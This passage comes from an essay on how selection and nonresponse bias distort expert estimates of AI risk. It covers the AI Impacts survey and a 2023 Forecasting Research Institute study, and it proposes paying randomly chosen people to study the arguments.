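A newspaper could report that people who study the danger full time give it nearly four times the probability their peers do, even if all of them answered honestly and none had learned anything by joining the field.

Polls of people who build AI can be biased the other way, because those who find the technology too dangerous may refuse to work on it. Nonresponse can also bias the results. Most of the researchers invited to the latest AI Impacts survey didn't reply, and those worried about AI may have been more or less likely to reply than the others.

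A funder can't correct for this just by ignoring the specialists. Some of the 100 may have been worried because they understood an argument the other 900 had never heard. It would help to know what people thought before they entered the field and whether studying the problem changed their estimates.

Paying outsiders to study the question is another way to tell whether experts' estimates reflect what they have learned or who chose to enter the field. The Forecasting Research Institute did roughly this in 2023, and the skeptics barely changed their estimates after 80 hours of work. But it had chosen them because they were skeptical. It had found the worried experts through the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common, and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. A fairer test would be to pick capable people at random, record their estimates on the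 first day and pay them to spend several months studying the arguments.
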